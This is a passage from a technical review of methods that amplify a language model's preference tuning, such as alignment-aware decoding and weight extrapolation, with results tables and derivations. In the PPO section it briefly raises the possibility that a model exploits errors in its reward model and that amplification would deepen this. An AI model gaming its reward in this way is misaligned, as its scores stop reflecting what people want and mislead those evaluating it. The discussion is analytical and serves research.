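| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 84% | 81% |
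| Argilla, Qwen 0.6B | −0.86 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 1.99 | 2.33 | 80% | 52% |
| OpenRLHF, Qwen 4B | 2.63 | 3.56 | 4.48 | 5.29 | 5.45 | 79% | 54% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 8B | −1.13 | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 | 60% | 57% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 13.25 | 13.64 | 14.15 | 15.57 | 19.27 | 78% | 72% |
| Nectar, Llama 8B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 | 99% | 75% |

Across all 24 combinations, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding of the tuned model on 60% to 99% of prompts, and it beat amplification at γ = 3 on 52% to 89%. Berdoz and colleagues claim win rates of 70–99% over their baselines on the project's web page. That range is too generous, because every win rate on HH-RLHF is below 70%, as are many of those against amplification at γ = 3.

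The advantage of alignment-aware decoding over γ = 3 varies a great deal. Setting γ = 3 achieves 92% of the method's gain over the tuned model with Qwen 4B on the OpenRLHF data, but about a third with Llama 8B on Skywork. Strength may not explain all of that advantage, because the paper presents the filter as part of alignment-aware decoding. If the fixed-strength runs had no filter, unlikely tokens could have lowered their scores.

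### How much depends on light tuning

In the UltraFeedback row, DPO raised the score by only 0.11. Training small matrices on a tenth of the data had hardly changed the model, which left a lot of room for amplification. Berdoz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The 3B results allow a direct comparison:

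| Dataset | LoRA, tuned | LoRA, AAD | AAD wins | Full, tuned | Full, AAD | AAD wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.68 | 2.21 | 86% | 1.04 | 1.59 | 70% |
| Argilla | 2.48 | 5.64 | 86% | 3.64 | 5.25 | 79% |
| OpenRLHF | 4.54 | 7.28 | 88% | 4.91 | 6.26 | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | −1.83 | −0.97 | 61% | 0.18 | 0.29 | 54% |
| Skywork | 8.45 | 13.71 | 72% | 11.50 | 13.40 | 61% |
| Nectar | 1.45 | 3.63 | 98% | 2.46 | 3.45 | 89% |

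Full fine-tuning produced a better model on every dataset, but the gain from amplifying that model was about an eighth to a half as large. Berdoz and colleagues explain that a fully trained model has already learned more of the preferences, leaving less for the decoder to add.

On five of the six datasets in the table, the amplified LoRA model outscores the amplified fully tuned model, even though it scores lower before amplification. Better training evidently does not guarantee a better log-ratio. A test of training time supports this. The 3B model's score on Skywork under alignment-aware decoding fell sharply after the first epoch of DPO and then levelled off.

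Amplification at γ = 3 also beat alignment-aware decoding in three of the twelve combinations with full fine-tuning. On HH-RLHF, it scored 0.26 against −0.06 for the 1B model and 0.47 against 0.29 for the 3B model, and alignment-aware decoding won only 30% and 35% of the prompts. On Skywork, it scored 2.00 against 1.55 for the 1B model. There, alignment-aware decoding won only 51% of the prompts even against the tuned model with greedy decoding. Best-of-2 beat it once, by 4.07 to 4.04, for the 1B model on the OpenRLHF data.

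Using a fixed strength can lower a model's score. For the fully tuned 3B model on UltraFeedback, γ = 3 reduced the score from 1.04 to 0.50. Berdoz and colleagues chose β = 4 because it worked best across several settings, so tuning the strength for each model might have raised scores and narrowed the lead of alignment-aware decoding.

Full fine-tuning shrank the benefit, but more preference data increased it. Berdoz and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 3B model on growing shares of the Skywork data. Against best-of-2, alignment-aware decoding won 51.1% of prompts with 1% of the data, 72.4% with 25% and 74.6% with all of it. They present this as evidence that the method helps when data are scarce, but at 1% its average score was lower than that of best-of-2 (−2.59 against −2.11). Weight extrapolation shows the opposite trend. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), the best extrapolation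 strength for one model fell from 8 after DPO on 10% of the data to 0.3 after DPO on all of it.

Best-of-2 draws random samples, and on Skywork it scored below greedy decoding for several of the smaller models. The growing lead over best-of-2 may therefore be weak evidence of how the lead over greedy decoding changes with more data.

The training penalty, β, mattered less than the amount of training. On Argilla, raising β lowered the scores of greedy decoding, best-of-2 and alignment-aware decoding, but alignment-aware decoding's score fell the least. This is expected because a larger β mainly shrinks the log-ratios, and shrinking them all by the same factor does not change which is highest.

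### Larger searches and PPO

Best-of-2 is a weak baseline, so Berdoz and colleagues also compared alignment-aware decoding with best-of-N for larger N. They used the oracle both to choose the best of the N responses and to score it. This favours best-of-N, because it directly optimises the score used in the comparison, and the oracle was trained on ten times as much data as the tuned model. Alignment-aware decoding still matched or exceeded best-of-50. This is strong evidence that the method raises oracle scores, but it can't show whether people would agree with those scores.

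Ordinary beam search on the tuned model did much worse than alignment-aware decoding. For the 3B model on Argilla, Skywork and Nectar, wider beams brought little or no improvement, and alignment-aware decoding did better at every beam width.

Combining the two by searching for the response with the highest total log-ratio made the score on Skywork drop quickly as the number of beams grew, even with the filter tightened to 0.7. Rafailov and colleagues had seen something similar when they widened their search over summaries. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the drop to positions where the next token is obvious, so they added an entropy gate, which falls back on the tuned model's most likely token where entropy is low. With the gate, wider beams raised the score.

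The method was least reliable on models trained with PPO. Berdoz and colleagues trained a Llama model for 20,000 episodes, with the weaker reward models supplying the reward, and measured these oracle scores:

| Dataset | Tuned with PPO, greedy | Best-of-2 | γ = 3 | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argilla | 2.09 | 2.51 | 3.33 | 4.46 |
| Nectar | 1.79 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.68 |
| Skywork | 7.22 | 10.40 | 3.48 | 3.02 |

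On Skywork, both kinds of amplification more than halved the score, and alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding on only 29% of prompts. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the way PPO changes the model, but the reward model may also have contributed. The one used for training on Skywork ranked 78.1% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% on Argilla and 93.0% on Nectar. If the model had started to exploit errors in that reward, amplification would have made it exploit them more. These results are too mixed to rely on for a PPO-trained model without first testing amplification on it.

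### How far to trust the scores

The oracles make many mistakes, with accuracy on held-out pairs ranging from 70.2% for HH-RLHF to 92.3% for Argilla. Random mistakes would pull the win rates towards 50% and make the method look weaker than it is. Systematic bias is more worrying, and it is a risk here because the oracle and the tuned model learned from the same labels for four of the datasets. If annotators favoured lists or a confident tone, the model would have learned to produce them through DPO, and the oracle would have learned to reward them. Amplification would then raise the win rate by exaggerating these features.

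Berdoz and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to judge responses on AlpacaEval, which avoids this circularity. Alignment-aware decoding won most of these comparisons too, but it lost to greedy decoding for Qwen 0.6B trained on Nectar. The Nectar oracle had scored it higher than greedy decoding on 84% of prompts for the same model. Both sets of prompts came from AlpacaEval, so the disagreement comes mainly from the judges. At least on small models, a method can have a large lead in reward score and still produce answers that a different judge rates as worse.

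The most realistic test used OLMo 2, whose developer has published both SFT and DPO checkpoints. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding of the tuned model on 71.5% of AlpacaEval prompts for the 7B model and 75.2% for the 13B model. Margins this large make it unlikely that the method works only on the small, lightly tuned models in the main experiments.

In a study with 502 judgments, people preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding of the tuned model 58.7% of the time. The paper does not report how many of those judgments compared these two methods. If all of them did, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 63%. If only 100 did, it is about 49% to 68%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The human result supports a modest improvement, well below what the reward models suggest.

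### Longer answers

Neither the reward scores nor the AlpacaEval results are corrected for length, and there is good reason to expect longer answers from this decoder. It chooses the token that ends a response by the same rule as every other token. Suppose an answer is complete, and the tuned model gives the end token a probability of 0.60 and "However" 0.10, while the reference model gives them 0.70 and 0.08. Greedy decoding would stop there, but alignment-aware decoding writes "However" because it passes the filter and has the higher log-ratio. A slight tendency towards longer answers can thus make the decoder continue whenever a continuation is plausible.

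One of the paper's examples asks the tuned model to assign a Google Nest thermostat to one of four shop departments. With greedy decoding, the model answers "Smart Home". With alignment-aware decoding, it gives the same department in a 33-word sentence that explains what the thermostat does. Berdoz and colleagues count the explanation as more helpful, and many judges would agree, but the prompt asked only for the department.

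Other work on preference tuning, such as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), reports AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate instead. Without length control, readers can't tell how much of the 71.5% or the 75.2% comes from response length.

### Tests by other researchers

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments on alignment-aware decoding, but two papers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University test amplification at finite strengths with the length correction. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with SFT on 200,000 conversations and then DPO on UltraFeedback, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the models' answers. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the same scores for the fully tuned models and add results for amplifying them at γ = 1. The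 AlpacaEval columns give win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder questions.

| Model | Raw AlpacaEval, tuned → γ = 1 | Length-controlled, tuned → γ = 1 | Arena-Hard, tuned → γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0 → 25.7 | 20.2 → 28.6 | 26.2 → 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9 → 34.7 | 25.2 → 36.5 | 45.5 → 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.5 → 5.0 | 11.4 → 4.5 | 11.6 → 19.8 |
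| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4 → 5.0 | 8.4 → 4.5 | 15.6 → 9.9 |

For the two larger models, about four fifths of the gain on AlpacaEval remains after correcting for length. This is the best evidence that amplifying a preference-tuned model can improve its answers and not merely lengthen them. Both models were fully fine-tuned on the whole preference dataset.

The results for the two smaller models are harder to interpret. Both models have the same amplified AlpacaEval scores, 4.50 on one version of the measure and 4.97 on the other. A chance match is very unlikely, so at least one model's pair is probably a copying error. The Llama scores look more suspect, because that model's Arena-Hard score rose by eight points while its AlpacaEval score supposedly fell by more than half. Qwen 1.5B's Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores also fell, so amplification probably harmed that model.

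Zhu, Xie and colleagues also retrained the fully tuned Qwen 7B with different penalties, which incidentally tests the theory. They had tuned the model at β = 0.01, so amplifying it with γ = 1 should approximate training at β = 0.005. Retraining at β = 0.005 raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to only 26.9%, while amplification raised it to 36.5%. One likely reason is that a single epoch at a low learning rate stops far short of the optimum for either penalty. Halving β then changes little, whereas amplification doubles whatever change the training made. For a chat model like this one, amplification seems to act more like further training than a weaker penalty.

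### Effects outside the preference benchmarks

Berdoz and colleagues did not benchmark knowledge, reasoning or safety. Their HH-RLHF oracle was trained partly on harmlessness judgments, but its score combines harmlessness with helpfulness, and the gains on that dataset were among the smallest.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang measured several of these abilities on a different kind of tuned model. They added one layer at the bottom of the network, initialised it to change nothing, and trained only that layer with DPO. A single model can then give both the tuned predictions, by using the layer, and the reference predictions, by skipping it. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

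| Benchmark | Llama 8B: reference | Tuned | γ = 1 | Qwen 7B: reference | Tuned | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.0 | 60.7 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.3 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.1 |

Truthfulness improved and knowledge hardly changed, but arithmetic got worse. In Qwen, tuning had already lowered the GSM8K score by 9.5 points, and amplification lowered it by another 7.2, much as the rule would predict. In Llama, tuning had improved arithmetic, but amplification more than undid the improvement. An ability that improves during tuning can therefore still decline under amplification, so developers need to test the abilities they care about at the strength they intend to use.

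The preference gains were also smaller with this layer. For Llama 8B, going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 17.9% to 21.1%, but the length-controlled rate only from 20.5% to 20.9%. Length does account for most of the apparent gain here. For Qwen 7B, a little over half of the raw gain remained after controlling for length.

Amplification also weakened performance in multi-turn conversation. On MT-Bench's two-part questions, it raised Qwen 7B's score on the first question from 8.21 to 8.51 but lowered its score on the follow-up from 6.70 to 5.58. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the drop to the preference data, which contain only single exchanges. When they kept γ = 1 for the first answer but used λ = 0.3, which blends the two models, for the second, the follow-up score rose to 7.71. The added layer may also have contributed to the drop, because amplification raised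 the follow-up score of the fully tuned version of the same model from 7.80 to 8.28.

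## Extrapolating weights instead of outputs

Amplifying outputs usually means running two models for every token. Weight extrapolation does the subtraction once, on the parameters, and produces a single new model that runs at the usual cost. With θ standing for the full list of a model's parameters,

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\gamma\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

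If tuning moved a parameter from 0.20 to 0.24, γ = 0.5 moves it further, to 0.26. The two models must have the same architecture so that every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other.

### Task vectors and adapters

Researchers call the difference between tuned and reference parameters a task vector. In task arithmetic, they add these vectors to a model to give it abilities, subtract them to remove abilities, and sum several to combine abilities. Weight extrapolation, the simplest case, multiplies a single task vector by 1 + γ and adds it to the reference model.

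A larger multiple can strengthen some abilities and weaken others. *SLIM* (2026) merges several tuning effects in chosen proportions and, in tests on Gemma 2 9B, also multiplies the whole mixture by a common factor. At a factor of 1.5, the safety score rose from 84.1 to 91.9 and the mathematics score fell from 71.6 to 65.0, while the average over five abilities hardly changed. At 2.5, safety reached 97.2 but mathematics fell to 37.1.

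LoRA makes weight extrapolation especially easy. A LoRA adapter turns an original matrix *W* into *W* + *sBA*, where *A* and *B* are the small trained matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. Multiplying *s* by 1 + γ is exactly weight extrapolation, where the reference is the model without its adapter. The factor must be applied to only one of *s*, *A* and *B*, because applying it to both *A* and *B* would scale the update by (1 + γ)².

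### How closely weights and outputs agree

Let *f(s)* be a token's logit when the parameters are θ_ref + *s*(θ_tuned − θ_ref). Then *f*(0) is the reference model's logit and *f*(1) is the tuned model's. Output amplification draws a straight line through these two values and reads it at 1 + γ, whereas weight extrapolation computes *f*(1 + γ) itself. Expanding around the tuned model gives

$$f(1+\gamma)=f(1)+\gamma f'(1)+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}f''(1)+\dots$$

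for weight extrapolation. The same expansion gives *f*(0) = *f*(1) − *f′*(1) + ½*f″*(1) − …, so output amplification yields

$$f(1)+\gamma\,[f(1)-f(0)]=f(1)+\gamma f'(1)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}f''(1)+\dots$$

The first-order terms are identical. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a gap of about

$$\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{2}\,f''(1).$$

The slope *f′* is proportional to the weight change, and the curvature *f″* is proportional to the square of that change. If training had moved the weights half as far in the same direction, the log-ratios would be roughly half as large, but the gap would be only a quarter as large. The factor multiplying the curvature is 0.375 at γ = 0.5, 1 at γ = 1 and 10 at γ = 4. For γ between −1 and 0 it is at most 0.125 in size, so blending weights is much like blending outputs.

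A model with one parameter *w* shows the effect. Suppose it can answer only "No" or "Yes", and the log-odds of "No" are *w*² − 3. The square represents the products of weights that arise when one layer feeds another. Fine-tuning raises *w* from 1.0 to 1.4.

| γ | *w* after extrapolation | "No", amplified outputs | "No", extrapolated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
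| 1 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.94 | 0.998 |

Here the curvature is 0.32, and the log-odds differ by 0.32 at γ = 1 and by 3.2 at γ = 4, as the formula predicts. The curve bends upwards, so extrapolating the weights has a stronger effect than amplifying the outputs. If the log-odds were 4*w* − *w*² − 5, the curve would bend downwards and peak at *w* = 2. Output amplification at γ = 4 would then raise the probability of "No" from 0.20 to 0.77, but weight extrapolation would go past the peak and the probability would fall to 0.12, its value in the reference model. Output amplification always moves the odds between two tokens in the same direction as tuning did, but weight extrapolation is only guaranteed to do so for small steps.

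Neither extrapolating weights nor extrapolating outputs reproduces the exact optimum for whole responses. The per-token rule's error is also second-order, because the sums it discards exceed one by about γ(1 + γ)/2 times a measure of how much tuning changed the next prediction. This measure is always positive, but a network's curvature can have either sign, so extrapolating the weights may reduce the error or add to it.

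Weight extrapolation also loses the usual plausibility filter, which needs the tuned model's probabilities at every step. To first order, extrapolation inflates the probabilities of very unlikely tokens just as output amplification does. A user can filter on the extrapolated model's own probabilities instead, but some of those tokens may already be inflated enough to pass.

### Gains on twelve open chat models

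ExPO, from Zheng and colleagues, is the best-known early test. They also justify the method with a first-order argument, but theirs is about a score for how well a model matches human preferences. If that score is still rising where training stopped, a small step further along the same line should raise it again. The argument fails if training has already reached or passed the peak.

They applied ExPO to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters that had been trained with DPO or RLHF. For each model, they tried strengths between 0.1 and 0.5 on a development set of prompts and kept the strength that gave the highest average reward score. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for seven of the models.

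| Model | γ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 |

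Length-controlled win rates rose for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The smallest of these gains could be noise on 805 prompts, but it is hard to attribute an improvement in all twelve models to chance. Seven models did best at a strength of 0.5, the largest tried, so larger values might have produced bigger gains.

Length control reduced the average gain in win rate from 4.4 points to 2.1. The reduction was largest for InternLM2 20B, from 10.1 points to 2.4. Before extrapolation, this model's raw win rate was already 11 points above its length-controlled one, which suggests that its answers were long enough to benefit from the judge's bias towards long answers. After extrapolation, the difference was 19 points. Most likely, tuning had taught the model to write long answers and extrapolation made them even longer.

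The effects on other abilities resemble those that Zhu, Zhang and Wang found when they amplified outputs. TruthfulQA scores rose for every model, and MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Arithmetic scores on GSM8K were erratic. They fell from 67.3% to 59.6% for the Llama model and from 62.6% to 59.4% for Tülu 2 70B, but rose from 11.4% to 27.3% for Zephyr beta at a strength of only 0.1. Such a small step is unlikely to have more than doubled the model's skill, so it may have changed the format of its answers so that the scoring program could read more of them.

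### How much training to extrapolate from

To find out when extrapolation works best, Zheng and colleagues trained Zephyr models with DPO on different shares of the 61,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback. All started from the same SFT checkpoint, which had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of data | Best γ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5.0 → 11.5 | 9.1 → 14.7 |
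| 10% | 8 | 5.9 → 17.9 | 10.4 → 16.3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | 12.9 → 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | 14.6 → 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | 17.3 → 20.2 |

Extrapolation raised the score of the model trained on 20% of the data from 12.9% to 21.3%. This was four points above the fully trained model without extrapolation and slightly above it with extrapolation. Berdoz and colleagues saw the same pattern when amplifying outputs, with lightly tuned models often outperforming thoroughly tuned ones after both had been amplified.

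The researchers chose γ using 1,000 development prompts, which gave extrapolation some extra information. As a check, they trained each model further on the preference pairs for those prompts. For the 20% model, this raised the reward score from 4.37 to 4.46, while extrapolation raised it to 6.08. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards extrapolation, because they used an outside reward model to choose γ but not to retrain the models.

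The task vector is a noisy estimate of what people prefer when there is too little training data. According to Zheng and colleagues, more data causes it to pick up spurious features, above all length. Preferred responses in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can lower its loss by writing longer responses. In the 40% model, even a small γ made responses much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The best scores generally came with responses of 500 to 600 tokens.

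They also trained the 20% model with higher learning rates or for more epochs. This raised its reward before extrapolation, but extrapolation then added less, and the peak reward was lower than with the original recipe. These models, too, soon produced long outputs.

Overfitting to length cannot fully explain the results, however. The model trained on all the data gained 2.8 points with length control, more than the 2.0 points of the model trained on 40%. Each data size had only one training run, so the 20% model's lead may be partly luck. The experiment is good evidence that a task vector's usefulness does not simply grow with training, but it does not establish 20% as the right amount of data.

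### Pairs of models that fail

The choice of reference model is more restricted with weights than with outputs. Zheng and colleagues tried four pairs other than an SFT model and its preference-tuned successor, again at strengths up to 0.5:

- a pretrained Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, where extrapolation made the reward score worse;
- versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, which come from different pretrained models, where the output collapsed;
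- two releases of OpenChat from the same pretrained model, where there was no benefit;
- two releases of Gemma's chat model, again with no benefit.

The collapse is specific to weights. Two training runs from different starting points can store the same ability in different parameters, and then the difference between their parameters has no useful meaning. Models tuned from the same starting point usually stay close enough that points on the line between their weights also work as models, a property called mode connectivity. Output amplification does not need this property because it compares predictions about the same tokens.

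Extrapolation may have failed with OpenChat and Gemma because the newer release did not start from the older one. In that case, quality could rise and then fall along the line between their weights. The newer model can be better than the older one but already be past the peak, so going further makes it worse. The researchers think the pretrained Mistral pair fails because SFT does not optimise for human preference.

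### The best distance after SFT and after reinforcement learning

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, tested how far to move along the line from the pretrained to the trained weights after different kinds of training. They trained five pretrained Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT on worked solutions and once with RLVR. They then multiplied each weight change by factors λ from 0 to 2, where λ = 1 gives the trained model, and looked for factors that beat the trained model both on mathematics and on seven unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

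Such factors lay below 1 for SFT and above 1 for RLVR. The trained Qwen3 8B models show why SFT has more to gain from a smaller λ. SFT raised the mathematics score from 31.3% to 47.3% but lowered the average on the other benchmarks from 51.4% to 48.5%. RLVR raised the mathematics score to 45.4% and the other average slightly, to 52.1%. Part of an SFT update therefore does damage that a smaller λ can undo and extrapolation worsens. After RLVR, accuracy on the other benchmarks stayed near the pretrained model's even beyond λ = 1.

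This fits the theoretical case against amplifying a fully trained SFT model. But the learning rate was also ten times higher for SFT, and Xu and colleagues note that learning rates and training progress can change the best factor. Going past λ = 1 also often lowered mathematics accuracy, so the result does not justify extrapolating after RLVR in general. Other researchers extrapolate the weight change between an early and a late checkpoint of a single reinforcement learning run, which leaves out the changes made before the early checkpoint.

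### Trading correctness for speed in code

Extrapolation can also change a model's behaviour without making it better overall. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used rewards of varying strictness to train models on programming-competition problems. The loosest reward accepted any program that passed the tests with small inputs, even if it used brute force and would be far too slow on large ones. The strictest required a program to pass every test. The runs with these two rewards started from the same SFT checkpoint.

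The researchers then extrapolated from the loose model past the strict one, using the loose model as the reference. As in the pairs that failed with ExPO, neither model descends from the other, but these two runs have only one deliberate difference. With access to Python, the 32-billion-parameter model solved nearly the same share of hard problems at any γ from −1.5 to 0.5. As γ rose, steadily fewer of its programs exceeded their time or memory limits, and more gave wrong answers or crashed. Beyond this range, the model increasingly ran out of tokens before producing a valid program, and the solve rate dropped. The 7-billion-parameter model had a narrower safe range.

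At γ = 1, the extrapolated model's correct programs were 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems both models solved (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The speed-up was 1.30 on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. An extrapolated model can thus show more of a trained trait than any of the trained models, while doing worse on something that training traded off against that trait.

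The set of problems the model solves can also change a lot with the strength even when the solve rate stays flat. Across the whole range of strengths, the models always solved 24% of the hard problems and never solved 29%, while success on the remaining 47% depended on the strength. Splitting 250 attempts per problem among five models from different points on the line raised the chance of at least one correct program by 3.3% over the best single model. The researchers chose those five on the same problems, which inflates the gain, but five models chosen this way also helped on a newer set of problems when the number of attempts was large enough.

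### Scaling the tuning inside the network

Between weights and outputs there is a third place to intervene. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running internal state, which the next layer receives. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, run the pretrained and the tuned version of each layer on the same state *x* and scale the difference:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+F^{\text{pre}}_l(x_l)+(1+\gamma)\,\big[F^{\text{tuned}}_l(x_l)-F^{\text{pre}}_l(x_l)\big].$$

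To first order, this method gives the same logits as the other two. The compute it requires is closer to that of amplifying outputs, since it runs both sets of layers for every token. It uses the pretrained model as the reference, so it scales the effects of all later training together.

γ ranged only from −0.25 to 0.25, but this was enough to change the opinions that models expressed in answers to yes-or-no questions. In Llama 2 13B, raising γ to 0.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, an unintended change that a developer who measured only helpfulness would miss. Tuned traits were easier to weaken than to strengthen. Across nine models and 23 traits, choosing γ to strengthen a trait raised agreement by 1.6% to 5.2% on average, while choosing it to weaken one lowered agreement by 2.8% to 25.2%.

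Choosing γ separately for each subject also improved MMLU accuracy by 1.0% to 2.7% on average. The best value could be negative, so these gains do not show that amplification helps. Nuti and colleagues offer the scaling as a way to study fine-tuning, not to raise benchmark scores.

### Choosing between weights and outputs

According to Liu and colleagues, mixing logits takes twice the time and memory of ordinary decoding. An extrapolated model has no such overhead and works with any software that runs the tuned model. It can also serve as a teacher for another model. Each strength tried in a search requires a new set of weights, but computing them takes far less work than training.

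Output amplification offers finer control because its strength can differ between users, prompts or, with a gate, single tokens. An extrapolated model applies one γ to everything, so offering several strengths means storing several models. With an adapter, however, a server can load the original model once and change the adapter's scale between requests.

Either method is reversible as long as the developer keeps the tuned model. A developer who has only the extrapolated weights and the reference can still recover the tuned weights as (θ_new + γθ_ref)/(1 + γ), apart from rounding. Someone who receives only the extrapolated model can't undo the change.

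There are few direct comparisons of the two methods' accuracy. Liu and colleagues also mixed the weights in their MT-Bench test of Zephyr-7B, and concluded that this works but performs worse than mixing logits. The test provides little evidence about extrapolation, because λ = 1 was already close to the best setting and neither method had much room to improve.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *EpiCoDe* and found that both improved accuracy. They trained four chat models with SFT for two epochs on Chinese-language law, mathematics or logic problems, and used the checkpoint after the first epoch as the reference. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks, with ten training runs for each.

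| Model | Tuned | Weights extrapolated | Outputs amplified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 52.2 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 64.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

Extrapolating weights did better on two models, and amplifying outputs did better on the other two. Extrapolating weights improved on the tuned model in 102 of 120 runs, and amplifying outputs did so in 95. The difference was large only for Llama, so computing requirements and control will usually be better grounds than accuracy for choosing between the methods.

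These gains after SFT seem to conflict with the results of Xu and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Tao and colleagues tested only the task they had trained on, so they would not have seen damage to performance on other tasks. They also used an intermediate checkpoint as their reference, which restricts the task vector to what the model learned in the second epoch.

The last column combines the methods. It first extrapolates the weights with strength μ, then amplifies the new model's outputs with strength ν, subtracting the *tuned* model. To first order, the result is

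$$f(1)+\mu(1+\nu)\,[f(1)-f(0)],$$

which is the same as using either method alone at strength μ(1 + ν). The combination improved on the tuned model in 117 of 120 runs. If the searches for the single methods' best strengths were wide enough, its advantage must come from the curvature that the first-order formula leaves out.

In the second step, subtracting the tuned model worked best throughout. Subtracting the first-epoch checkpoint often gave no improvement over extrapolation alone, and subtracting the original chat model often left accuracy lower than the tuned model's, especially in mathematics. Tao and colleagues attribute these differences to shared errors, which cancel in the subtraction only if the two models are similar enough to make the same mistakes.

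## Measured gains over reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

The measured gains from amplifying finished reasoning models are small, and most are no larger than the noise in the tests. The best-documented gain is 2.8 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Extrapolating from the early part of a training run has worked better, because it can replace later training.

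### RLVR changes few tokens

RLVR leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang and colleagues generated solutions with the pretrained model. Whenever it drew a token that training had made much less likely, they drew a replacement from the tuned model. They tested this with DAPO-32B and ORZ-32B, both tuned from Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason-14B, tuned from Qwen3-14B. Replacing about 10% of the tokens was enough to match the tuned model on AIME 2024, while replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

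They trace this sparsity to the training gradient. If the model gave a sampled token the probability *p*, the gradient with respect to the logits has a total size of

$$2\,|w|\,(1-p),$$

where *w* depends mainly on the reward. That is 0.02|*w*| for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.8|*w*| for one with a probability of 0.10. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain, so training hardly affects them. When the researchers used top-p sampling at 0.95 to keep unlikely tokens out of the training samples, the trained model was substantially less accurate.

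Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a simpler rule on Qwen3-4B. When the pretrained and tuned models agree on the most likely token, the rule samples from the pretrained model. Otherwise, it uses the tuned model's most likely token. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using the tuned model's tokens at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning (95% interval 77% to 109%). The table shows the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem.

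| What the pretrained model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| No help | 10.0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| The tuned model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| The word "Wait", forced by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| *Tuned model alone* | 19.3% |

The tuned model habitually opens with "Alright", and that word alone accounts for about a third of the gain. Most of the rest depends on the tuned model's later token choices. These few tokens also change the text around them, making solutions nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's.

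The tuned model writes "Wait" far more often than the pretrained one, but forcing the word in at set places seriously hurt performance. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the pretrained model never solved alone, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The behaviour learned through RLVR therefore seems to depend heavily on context. This favours the log-ratio over fixed rules, because the software recomputes it at every position.

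### Selective extrapolation

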